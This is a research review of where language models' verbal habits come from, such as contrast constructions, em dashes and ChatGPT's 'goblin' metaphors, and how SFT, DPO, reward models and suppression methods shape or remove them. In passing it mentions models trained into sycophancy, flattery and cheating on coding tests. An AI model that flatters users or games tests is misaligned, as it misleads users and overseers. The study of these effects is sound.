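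The difference disappears after adjusting for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text. The adjusted odds of winning for an answer with the construction are 0.95 times those for an answer without it in Tülu 3's data (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33) and 1.04 times in Olmo 2's (0.84 to 1.29). The data don't support a preference for the construction, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. By the formula for the optimum of preference training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the Olmo 2 interval covers everything from a sixfold fall in the odds of using the construction to a nearly thirteenfold rise.

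The habit could have spread from English, which has the same construction and may supply many more examples. This explanation fits Tülu 3 less well, because *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* analysed the same preference data and found that answers containing the English "not X but Y" were less likely to win than others of similar length (odds ratio 0.81). If DPO did make Tülu 3 use the Mandarin form more, the cause may be some broader, unmeasured quality of the winning answers, such as a more rhetorical style.

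### The open models lack the commercial excess

Even after DPO, the open models use the contrast far less than the commercial ones, so their training pipelines did not reproduce whatever makes the commercial models use it so often. Ten of the 12 checkpoints were below 0.5 occurrences per 10,000 Chinese characters, which is about half the human rate. The highest reached 1.41, well below GLM's 2.38.

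"Rather than" shows the same gap in English. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* found that computational linguists used it about seven times as often in 2026 papers as in 2019 papers. The study also gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the rest. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used "rather than" in every paper, and three recent Claude models used it in nearly every one. Tülu 3 used it in 14 of 91 papers after SFT, 18 after DPO and 16 after the final reinforcement-learning stage. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect of DPO, but Tülu 3 clearly did not pick up the commercial models' habit at any stage.

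Tülu 3's preference data, where GPT-4o was the judge, did slightly favor "rather than": after adjustment for length, an answer with the phrase had 1.09 times the odds of winning. In two datasets of human choices, the odds ratios were 1.37 and 1.24. Four reward models also scored sentences from scientific papers higher with their "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length, in 67 to 71% of cases. All four belong to the Skywork family, so they may share a quirk. The human results are the clearest sign so far that people favor answers with a construction many readers dislike, although those answers may also have been better in ways the analysis didn't control for.

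Age may explain why the open models lack the habit. GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words when writing from 2019 abstracts, slightly less than the original authors' 0.11. GPT-5.6-sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6-sol 1.98 times. Tülu 3 is built on a Llama model from 2024, when OpenAI's own model did not have the habit either. Several of the checkpoints in the Mandarin study are about as old, and all are small. Researchers who look for the source of a 2026 habit in these models may be studying ones trained before developers introduced whatever caused it.

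One possible explanation is a change in what developers ask judges to reward. The "rather than" study conjectures that models learn to look careful by naming a stronger claim and disowning it. It found some support in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose creators randomly assigned the system instruction for each answer. Models told to be honest had 1.15 times the odds of using "rather than" and 1.34 times the odds of using "not X but Y", compared with models told to be helpful. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the instruction affected the wording. But the models date from 2023, the effect is modest, and an instruction in the prompt is different from a training objective.

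### Two accounts of the em dash

The em dash is perhaps the best-known supposed mark of machine prose. One 2026 study traces its overuse to training data and post-training, while another from the same year finds that models use it less than people do.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces assistants' use of em dashes to Markdown, a way of formatting plain text in which symbols mark headings, lists and bold type. Initial training includes a great deal of Markdown because software documentation and many web forums use it. Freeburg proposes that models learn from it to treat dashes as boundaries between units of text, and that post-training strengthens or weakens this tendency. An assistant told to write plain prose drops the headings and bullet points, but the em dash survives because it is also ordinary punctuation.

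To test this, Freeburg asked 12 assistants for essays of 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, while two Llama models used none. In eight published human essays the average was 3.23, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. "Overuse" therefore depends heavily on which writers one chooses for comparison. A second experiment gave four of the models increasingly strict instructions, with these results per 1,000 words:

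| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Avoid Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Avoid Markdown and em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 behaved as the theory predicts when told to avoid Markdown. Claude Opus 4.6 did not, because it dropped nearly all its em dashes under the same instruction, which didn't mention them. The theory can explain this difference by attributing it to post-training, but it could explain almost any result that way, a weakness Freeburg acknowledges. The study also did not measure how dashes occur in any training corpus. Freeburg discusses an alternative explanation from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, that models picked up the em dash from digitised nineteenth-century books.

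The only comparison across training stages used Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the instruct model none in 9,241. Freeburg interprets the four as a sign of a latent tendency that Meta's post-training removed. But if both models had used em dashes at the same underlying rate, all four would have appeared in the base model's text about 5% of the time, so even the decline is uncertain. The base model's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is also far below the human average, so it is poor evidence that initial training creates a tendency to overuse em dashes.

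The case for post-training is stronger because the differences between developers are so large. GPT-4.1's rate is more than seven times the 1.43 that Freeburg measured for the newer GPT-5.4. Freeburg also cites a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. A developer can evidently change the habit, but the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI used example answers, a reward or a system prompt.

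Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features in the output of 13 existing models and compared the counts with samples of the models' training corpora, or with the Pile, a public corpus, when the training data were unavailable. On average, the models used em dashes at 18.4% of the corpus rate.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of models. Ten of Mahapatra's 13 were open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Four of those ten were versions of Llama, which also had very low rates in Freeburg's tests. An average over these models is weak evidence about GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, neither of which Mahapatra tested.

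GPT-4o mini appears in both studies, and both found that it used em dashes at 1.29 times the rate in their own human text. But its absolute rate was 4.16 per 1,000 words in one study and about 0.5 in the other. The human rates differ by the same factor, 3.23 against about 0.4, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Literary and journalistic essays would contain more em dashes than the Pile, which includes a lot of computer code, but that does not explain the eightfold difference in the model's own rate. The prompts may have played a part, since Mahapatra asked for detailed analyses of subjects such as remote work, which tend to produce headings and lists. The studies still disagree on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used em dashes at 2.3 times the human rate in Freeburg's study, while no model in Mahapatra's exceeded 1.29 times.

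### Does the style exist before post-training?

Mahapatra claims more broadly that the "AI voice" does not come from instruction tuning or RLHF. Base models already differed from the corpora on most of the 24 features. For instance, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as it appears in the Pile. Between the base and instruct versions of four models, the average ratio to the corpus changed by −14%, +138%, +174% and +1,194%, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

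The base models' differences from the human baseline are hard to interpret because all 15 prompts asked for expository writing, while the baseline, the Pile, contains text of every kind. A person asked to analyse the ethics of genetic engineering would also use "in conclusion" more often than the Pile does on average. Mahapatra treats this mismatch, which the study calls "context shift", as part of the explanation for the AI voice, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the base models have unusual habits at all. To find out, one would need to compare their output with human writing on the same 15 subjects.

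The lack of significant change after post-training is also weak evidence. Three of the four averages more than doubled, and a test with so few features, some with very large ratios, can easily miss a real effect. The averages are unstable too. The largest ratio comes from the instruct version of Olmo 1B, which used Markdown headers at about 2,097 times the rate in Dolma, its training corpus, and that feature alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the model's average. Headers are about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the Pile sample, so the same output would have a ratio of only about 2.6 against the Pile.

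Mahapatra also trained four small models from scratch with different strengths of a reward for less predictable output. A weak reward brought the average frequency of the features almost level with the corpus. A reward ten times stronger raised it to more than twice the corpus level, and the strongest lowered it to 78%. The strongest reward also made the model much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 48 to 787. The experiment shows that the objective used in initial training can alter style, but the features did not become steadily rarer as the reward grew stronger.

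### Separating SFT from preference training

The same training method can have very different effects depending on the data and the starting model. Karouzos and colleagues compared two branches of Olmo 3 that both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, and found that variety of meaning fell at different stages in each. The figures are changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

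| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (explicit reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (conversation) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO accounts for a large share of the lost variety in the Instruct branch but very little in the Think branch, so conclusions about its effect depend on which branch is studied. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the state of each model after SFT, since Think had little variety left for DPO to remove. Verbal tics could follow the same pattern. If SFT had already made a phrase very common, preference training might make it only slightly more common, even if the judges liked it.

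A habit that becomes more common during SFT may still come from feedback training. The Instruct branch learned partly from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If it copied a habit from them, its checkpoints would show the habit increasing during SFT, even if preference training at OpenAI had created it.

A phrase can become more common during DPO even if the ratings didn't favor it. In Tülu 3's data, 24 models wrote the answers and GPT-4o rated them. Contrasts could have become more common because the models whose answers GPT-4o rated highly for other reasons used more of them.

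Researchers could separate these explanations by starting several training runs from the same SFT checkpoint. One run would imitate only the winning answers, and another would use DPO on the complete pairs. If the tic rose equally in both, copying the winners would be enough to explain it. If it rose much more with DPO, the contrast between winners and losers would matter. Peng and colleagues also propose editing the construction in the preference pairs while keeping the prompts, sources and amount of training fixed, and repeating each run with different random seeds. If the tic became less common after the edit, that would tie it to the construction itself and not just to the kind of answer that contained it.

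## Experiments that strengthen or suppress a habit

The most direct way to test whether training examples taught a model a phrase is to edit the phrase out of the examples and retrain. Peng and colleagues propose this test for preference data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran it on Tülu 3's SFT data in *Chunky Post-Training*.

### A phrase traced to its source

Tülu 3 often ends its solution to a math problem with "I hope it is correct". The phrase has no effect on the model's accuracy, which makes it easy to study. Murray and colleagues traced it in four steps:

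1. They looked at which prompts produced the phrase and found that it followed problems in two parts, numbered 1 and 2 or labelled "Role A" and "Role B".
2. They searched the SFT data for the same combination and found more than 100,000 examples. When a prompt had parts numbered 1 and 2, the example answer contained the phrase 93% of the time.
3. They made copies of these examples without the phrase and trained models on different mixtures of originals and copies.
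4. They gave the models two-part problems and counted the phrase. Models that had never seen it in SFT never used it. In the other models, it became rarer as the researchers added more of the edited copies.

The copies kept everything except the phrase, so this is strong evidence that SFT taught it and that the phrase didn't need high scores from raters or a reward model. But this tic is unusually easy to trace because it is a fixed ending that comes from one kind of example. A word such as "delve" could be spread thinly over many datasets. The retrained models also didn't go through the later reinforcement-learning stages.

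### Habits that appear in the wrong context

Developers assemble SFT data from separate collections, each meant to teach one thing. If the prompts in one collection share an incidental feature, the model may treat that feature as a cue for the kind of answer the collection teaches. For example, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, with 85% of uses in one coding collection. The finished model sometimes writes code when someone asks an ordinary language question in very formal words. Murray and colleagues found this link by searching for training answers that resembled a faulty answer and counting which features their prompts shared. They didn't retrain a model to confirm it.

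Researchers also retrained models to study a more harmful habit, in which Tülu 3 denies true claims about inventions. Its training data includes a collection of about 11,000 prompts that teaches it to push back against users, and about 250 of these examples reject false claims about inventions. When the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, for instance, the example answer begins by stating that he did not. Tülu 3 applied this pattern too broadly. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that Franklin "did not invent the lightning rod", although he did. Removing the 250 examples made such mistakes less common, as did adding examples that accept true claims. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

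A verbal template can make an answer false even when the model has the right information. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, called 5+8=13 incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It also rejected 2+5=7 in all 20 trials when asked "Is 2+5=7?" but in none when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The cause is unknown because Murray and colleagues could not inspect Claude's training data.

Later training does not reliably remove habits that SFT introduced. Murray and colleagues followed three such habits through Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and final reinforcement-learning checkpoints. The model gave unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian, left out its usual introduction when a prompt contained "Write a Python function", and used a particular format for math solutions when the question had a long framing. They measured how much more often each habit occurred when its trigger was present. The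 later stages strengthened the habits in some cases and weakened them in others, but did not eliminate them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict whether a habit would strengthen or weaken.

Three habits are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that when preference training amplifies a phrase, the SFT examples may have determined which phrase it was.

### Training a model on its own answers

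Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a habit grows when each new model learns from the last one's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers first gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. The traits included sycophancy, superstitious optimism and "bliss", a mystical and effusive manner. They then ran four kinds of loop:

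| Loop | Starting point of each cycle | What the model learns from | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The original model | Its predecessor's answers to requests for advice | The trait persists or fades |
| Synthetic documents | The original base model | Documents its predecessor wrote freely | The trait persists or fades |
| Continual DPO | The previous cycle's model | Its predecessor's answers as winners, the original model's as losers | The trait often grows |
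| Restarted DPO | The original model | Pairs of the same kind | The trait mostly persists or fades |

GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the model they had first given the trait. Only 12 of the 270 document trials met this standard.

Amplification was also fragile in the SFT loops. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples and drew 30 or 40 new ones per cycle. With 26 starting examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The researchers then ran the case of growth ten more times from the same starting model, changing only the random seed, and the optimism never grew again. Sycophancy, which had also grown in one case, did so again in five of ten repeats. With larger datasets, traits stayed at about their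 starting strength, in some runs for at least 20 cycles.

Habits grew under continual DPO in a much wider range of settings than they did with restarts. This fits the formula for repeated preference training, in which a habit's odds multiply each round. The newest model's answers are always preferred, and the penalty for drifting is measured from the latest checkpoint, so nothing keeps the model close to the original. Restarting cancels the accumulated drift. Roe and colleagues found growth after restarts in only one configuration, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped after the second cycle.

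These results weaken the claim that reusing a model's answers is enough to make a habit grow. Copying usually passed the trait on at the same or lower strength. But none of the SFT loops included a judge choosing which answers to keep, so the study does not test the loop that OpenAI describes, in which rewarded answers become SFT examples. The continual DPO loop did have a judge, but an unrealistically consistent one. Real raters with a 52.4% preference would push the model much more weakly.

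The study also concerns personas more than phrases. It used two families of open models, small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. In the SFT and document loops, amplification usually made the text much worse. The superstitiously optimistic model ended up repeating lucky emojis, which a developer would notice at once. The damage from continual DPO was less obvious, because coherence scores often stayed high even as the average sentence became much shorter.

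Copying can spread a phrase from one company's model to another's even when it does not amplify the phrase. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found "testament to" 222 times per million words in a collection of model-written English and 7 times per million in a comparable human collection. The phrase appeared mainly in the output of instruction-tuned models and was rare or absent in the output of base models. The study suggests that developers pass on such formulas when they tune new models on synthetic text from older ones. It did not trace the phrase through any training data, but this explanation is compatible with the SFT loops. A phrase would need to become common in only one model before others could copy it.

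### Finding and blocking overused phrases

Other researchers have tried to remove habits without first establishing where they came from. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds a model's overused patterns, blocks them as the model writes, and uses the blocked passages to train the model to avoid them.

The researchers had each model answer 2,000 creative-writing prompts, then divided the frequency of every word, and of every two- or three-word sequence, by its frequency in human text. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do. That ratio is so large partly because the name is rare in human writing, which makes it a poor measure of how often a reader would see it. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", with the small words removed, was 1,192 times as frequent as in human text. Models share many of these habits, and "flickered"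 was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models tested.

The obvious way to block a word is to forbid its first token. But if a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" also removes every other word that starts with that token. Antislop waits until the whole pattern has appeared, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. With a ban of strength $s$, from 0 to 1, the new value is

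$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}.$$

At low strengths, this still allows a word that the context requires. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. A ban of strength 0.2 divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, leaving 0.0099. The sampler ignores any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, and "mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "tapestry", so the model writes "tapestry".

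At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern, including "It's not X, it's Y", without lowering the writing scores. But going back and choosing again cut the speed of text generation by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

### Training the phrases away

To avoid that delay, Paech and colleagues turned each correction into a training example. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model is about to write "Elara", the example marks "Elara" as rejected and offers alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), adjusts the scores the model gives these tokens just before it turns scores into probabilities. For a rejected token $r$ and a set $C$ of alternatives, the main part of the training loss is

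$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\!\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y_c - y_r,$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the two tokens' scores and $m$ is the lead that the alternative should have. The weight $w_c$ shrinks as the alternative approaches that lead and reaches zero when it gets there, so training stops pushing. Two further penalties limit side effects. One holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores, and the other lets the rejected token and its alternatives move more freely.

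The researchers compared FTPO with DPO on the same pairs, using Gemma 3 12B. The unmodified model scored 67.8 for writing quality, and they set its lexical diversity at 100.

| Method and size of list | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

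FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and did less damage. Part of DPO's disadvantage came from running it with $\beta = 0.1$. In a separate test with $\beta = 1$, DPO reduced quality by less than 1%, but it removed only about 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO removed only 66% on Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers trained just the final layer to avoid damaging the model.

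GPT-5 assigned the quality scores, grading spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. A stable score is good evidence that FTPO didn't break the model, but weaker evidence that readers would find the new prose at least as good, since AI judges can differ from people on style. Paech and colleagues leave a test with human raters to future work.

### Turning a construction down

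Banning every use of a phrase makes more sense for the name "Elara" than for a grammatical construction with legitimate uses. Boggia instead tried to bring emphatic contrasts down to the human rate. In informal question-and-answer writing, the Claude models already used these contrasts less than people did, and a general ban would widen that gap.

The remedies, all tested on Italian prompts, gave these rates per 10,000 words:

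| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, in oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, in argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the finished draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The starting rates vary because the tests used different prompts and models. Boggia's human reference rates were about 14 for oratory and 12 for argument, although the argument figure comes from one author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria.

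Three sizes of Claude received an instruction to write affirmatively and to avoid negating one idea in order to replace it with a stronger one. The resulting averages were close to the human rates, but the individual models' rates were not. The two larger models stopped using the figure of speech altogether, while the smallest still used it much more often than people do.

SFT offered finer control. Boggia trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and varied the strength of its contribution. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argument was 12.3, almost exactly the human reference. But the rate in oratory had already fallen to zero at half strength, and the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at one-quarter strength before it fell. A setting that suits one genre can therefore be wrong for another. These figures come from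 six prompts with six answers each.

Boggia's failed DPO run is weak evidence about preference training in general. It used fewer pairs and a smaller adapter than the SFT run, and the model learned to rank its training pairs correctly but didn't apply the preference in its own writing. Paech and colleagues did suppress phrases with DPO, training on single tokens at the exact point of choice.

None of these remedies shows what caused the contrast. SFT could remove a habit that RLHF had created, and a prompt could suppress one that came from the original training text. Boggia's claim that RLHF is part of the cause is therefore still an inference.

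### What replaces a banned phrase

A count can also fall because the model has replaced one form of a habit with another. Boggia's detector found only about half of the genuine corrections in a hand-labelled Italian sample, so a model that switched to a form the detector misses would appear to have improved. Paech and colleagues measured suppression by counting the patterns on their list. Their software can run extra rounds to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list set the quota of new patterns for those rounds to zero.

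*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* measured the replacements. The researchers gave 20 models lists of their own 20 most frequent character names and told them not to use them. They then calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the total number of characters. This sum splits into a part from names that were already common before the ban and a part from all other names. A ban that merely moves the habit to new names will lower one part and raise the other.

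Averaged over 19 models, the part from familiar names fell from 0.070 to 0.002. The part from other names rose from about 0.003 to 0.014. "Hemlock" became Gemma's most common name, while one Qwen model went from "Elara" to "Zog". In English stories, the share of characters whose names appear in official records of real names fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B was left out of the average because it rarely named its characters. When it received the list, it began to name them and called 78 of them "Zorvath".

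The study concludes that banned lists do not remove the problem, but its figures suggest that they reduce it. The overall chance of a shared name fell from about 7.3% to 1.6%, and the rise in new favourites offset only about a sixth of the drop in familiar names. The study reports the same pattern in a Gemma model whose weights had been retrained with FTPO, which used the banned names less and new favourites more.

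Substitution alone does not show that a reward still favours the old style. Even without such a reward, if a model skips a set of banned choices with total probability $B$, the probability of every other choice is multiplied by $1/(1-B)$. If banned names made up 60% of choices, each remaining name becomes 2.5 times as common. Names also have many interchangeable alternatives, whereas a sentence built on a contrast may need a whole new structure. Neither Boggia nor Paech and colleagues counted what replaced those sentences.

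Preference training could later bring back a removed habit if it still rewards that habit. Suppose FTPO cuts a phrase from 10% of answers to 1%, and the developer then resumes preference training from that model with judges who still slightly prefer the phrase. If the penalty on drift is weak enough, the phrase could become more common than it was before the removal. None of these studies resumed preference training after removing a habit.

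### The missing retraining experiment

No experiment like the one on "I hope it is correct" exists for preference training. Such an experiment would start with a model's SFT checkpoint and the reward model its developer used, then repeat the preference stage in three ways, each with several random seeds. An *ordinary* run would change nothing. In a *neutral* run, the reward model would score a copy of each answer with the phrase under study replaced by plain wording, so that using the phrase would not affect the reward. A *blocked* run would keep the ordinary reward but prevent the phrase from appearing in rollouts.

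If the phrase became common in the ordinary run but stayed rare in the neutral one, the reward for that wording would be the cause. If its use grew equally in both, something else would be the cause, perhaps other features of the winning answers. The blocked run would test whether the model substitutes similar phrases. If their use grew during that run beyond the increase the block alone produced at the start, that would suggest the reward favours a broader style. Researchers could also check the same models for changes beyond wording, as experiments that train models to sound warmer have done.

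OpenAI came closest to such an experiment when it removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins. Independent researchers could run the full comparison on Tülu 3 or Olmo, but these open models use the contrast construction and "rather than" far less than the commercial assistants in which people noticed these habits.

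## What OpenAI found when it investigated its own models

Outside researchers rarely see the rewards, rollouts or user traffic of the commercial models in which people notice verbal tics. OpenAI has all three for its own models, and it has published accounts of two cases in which it traced a change in ChatGPT's manner to training. The first was ChatGPT's mentions of goblins in 2025 and 2026, and the second was GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

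### The rise of "goblin"

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the investigators to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

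The creatures mostly turned up in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". These look like tics, since ovens have nothing to do with goblins. But OpenAI's percentages cover every use of the words, including reasonable ones such as "gremlin" in its old engineering sense of an unexplained fault. The company also gives no absolute rates, so a rise of 175% could mean going from 4 answers in a million to 11 in a million, or from 4 in a thousand to 11 in a thousand.

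GPT-5.4, which was in use by March 2026, brought a bigger increase, and this time the investigators looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option gave the model an instruction to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. Dividing mentions by responses in each group gives

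$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78,$$

so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the Nerdy personality as without it.

OpenAI argues that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration doesn't yet point to a reward as the cause. An instruction to be playful would lead to some mentions of creatures by itself, as OpenAI acknowledges, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

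### Auditing the rewards

The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It favoured the answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This is the strongest evidence in the investigation. It compares answers to the same task, so the result can't be due to creatures coming up more often in tasks that earned high scores. But the answers could have differed in other ways. One that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI doesn't report scoring the answers again with the goblins edited out, which would have separated the word's effect on the score from that of the surrounding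 style. Its conclusion that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" therefore goes somewhat beyond the published figures.

OpenAI also doesn't report the size of the advantage or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If 21 independent datasets were each as likely to favour the creatures as not, 16 or more would do so only about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence against a reward the investigators had suspected in advance, but weaker evidence against one they picked out of several because it stood out.

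OpenAI also doesn't explain what produced the reward scores. Mother Jones says human evaluators ranked the playful answers higher, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention human evaluators. The scores could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from an AI judge given a description of the personality. The goblins are therefore evidence that feedback training can spread a tic, but we can't treat them as evidence about human taste. 9to5Mac implies that OpenAI set out to reward mythical metaphors, but OpenAI says it did so unknowingly.

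### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions in ChatGPT came from answers written without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions went from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.04% of the others.

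This fits the idea that a habit can spread because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. The result is still a correlation within training, and another reward could have slightly favoured the words in ordinary answers. OpenAI says one reward stood out but doesn't publish the results for the others.

Because both rates rose by the same factor, the ratio between them did not change. The training OpenAI tracked would therefore have made goblins more common everywhere without concentrating them further in Nerdy answers, which also weakens the earlier argument from concentration. If the same was true of real traffic, most of the 78-fold difference must have come from the prompt, the users or earlier rounds of training.

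The goblins led to a laboratory study of when a habit stays confined to the prompt a model learned it under. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models to use the word "goblin" under one of 15 system prompts, then tested them under the others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was the plain "You are a helpful assistant". One Llama model trained this way mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% on average under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the rest.

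Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close each prompt is to the model's default persona, the character it adopts without instructions. They averaged the model's hidden states over 10,000 web texts under each prompt, then measured how far each average was from the default's. Across four habits, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tests, a habit tended to spread less when the distance was greater. The average correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

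On this account, goblin mentions should have stayed mostly within answers to a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy. The two findings are compatible, however, because Zhao and colleagues measured a gap in percentage points, while OpenAI reported a proportional rise. A word can become several times as common in ordinary answers and still be far rarer there than in Nerdy ones. The training methods also differed. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate answers full of goblin mentions, whereas OpenAI scored its model on answers it wrote itself.

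Earlier training can make a later habit spread further, which matters for a commercial model that goes through many rounds of training. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt before teaching it sycophancy under a persona prompt, the average gap for sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. The first round had also moved the persona prompts closer to the default. OpenAI has not reported whether anything similar happened in its models.

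### GPT-5.5 and the attempted fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. A large drop was to be expected because, going by the figures above, giving former Nerdy users ordinary answers would alone have cut mentions by about two-thirds.

GPT-5.5 shows that this was not enough. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. The investigators found many answers containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in its supervised fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

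OpenAI blames the reuse of rewarded answers as SFT examples. The search supports one step in that explanation, since it found the words in the data. But "many" is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset or a comparison with human writing. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the faulty reward still in place, so its mentions of goblins could have come from the reward, the copied answers or both. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, copying alone usually passed a trait on without strengthening it, which is a reason not to assume that the copied answers were the main cause.

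For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. For GPT-5.5 itself, it added an instruction in Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 28 April 2026). The preceding lines, excerpted in Gizmodo, forbid platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y" and the equivalent with "rather than". OpenAI was evidently trying to suppress the contrast construction in the same model, but it has not published a comparable investigation of where that habit came from.

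Such an instruction hides a tic without removing it. Gizmodo also describes what appear to be chat logs from a Google employee, Barron Roth, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 outside Codex used "goblin" in several messages in one day. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want it to mention the creatures again.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to limit the spread during training. They trained a model to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, with a penalty that kept its answers without a system prompt close to the original model's. In the Llama model, mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. A developer might use a similar penalty to teach a playful personality without changing the default one. The developer would still need to filter reused answers, which could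 bring the goblins back.

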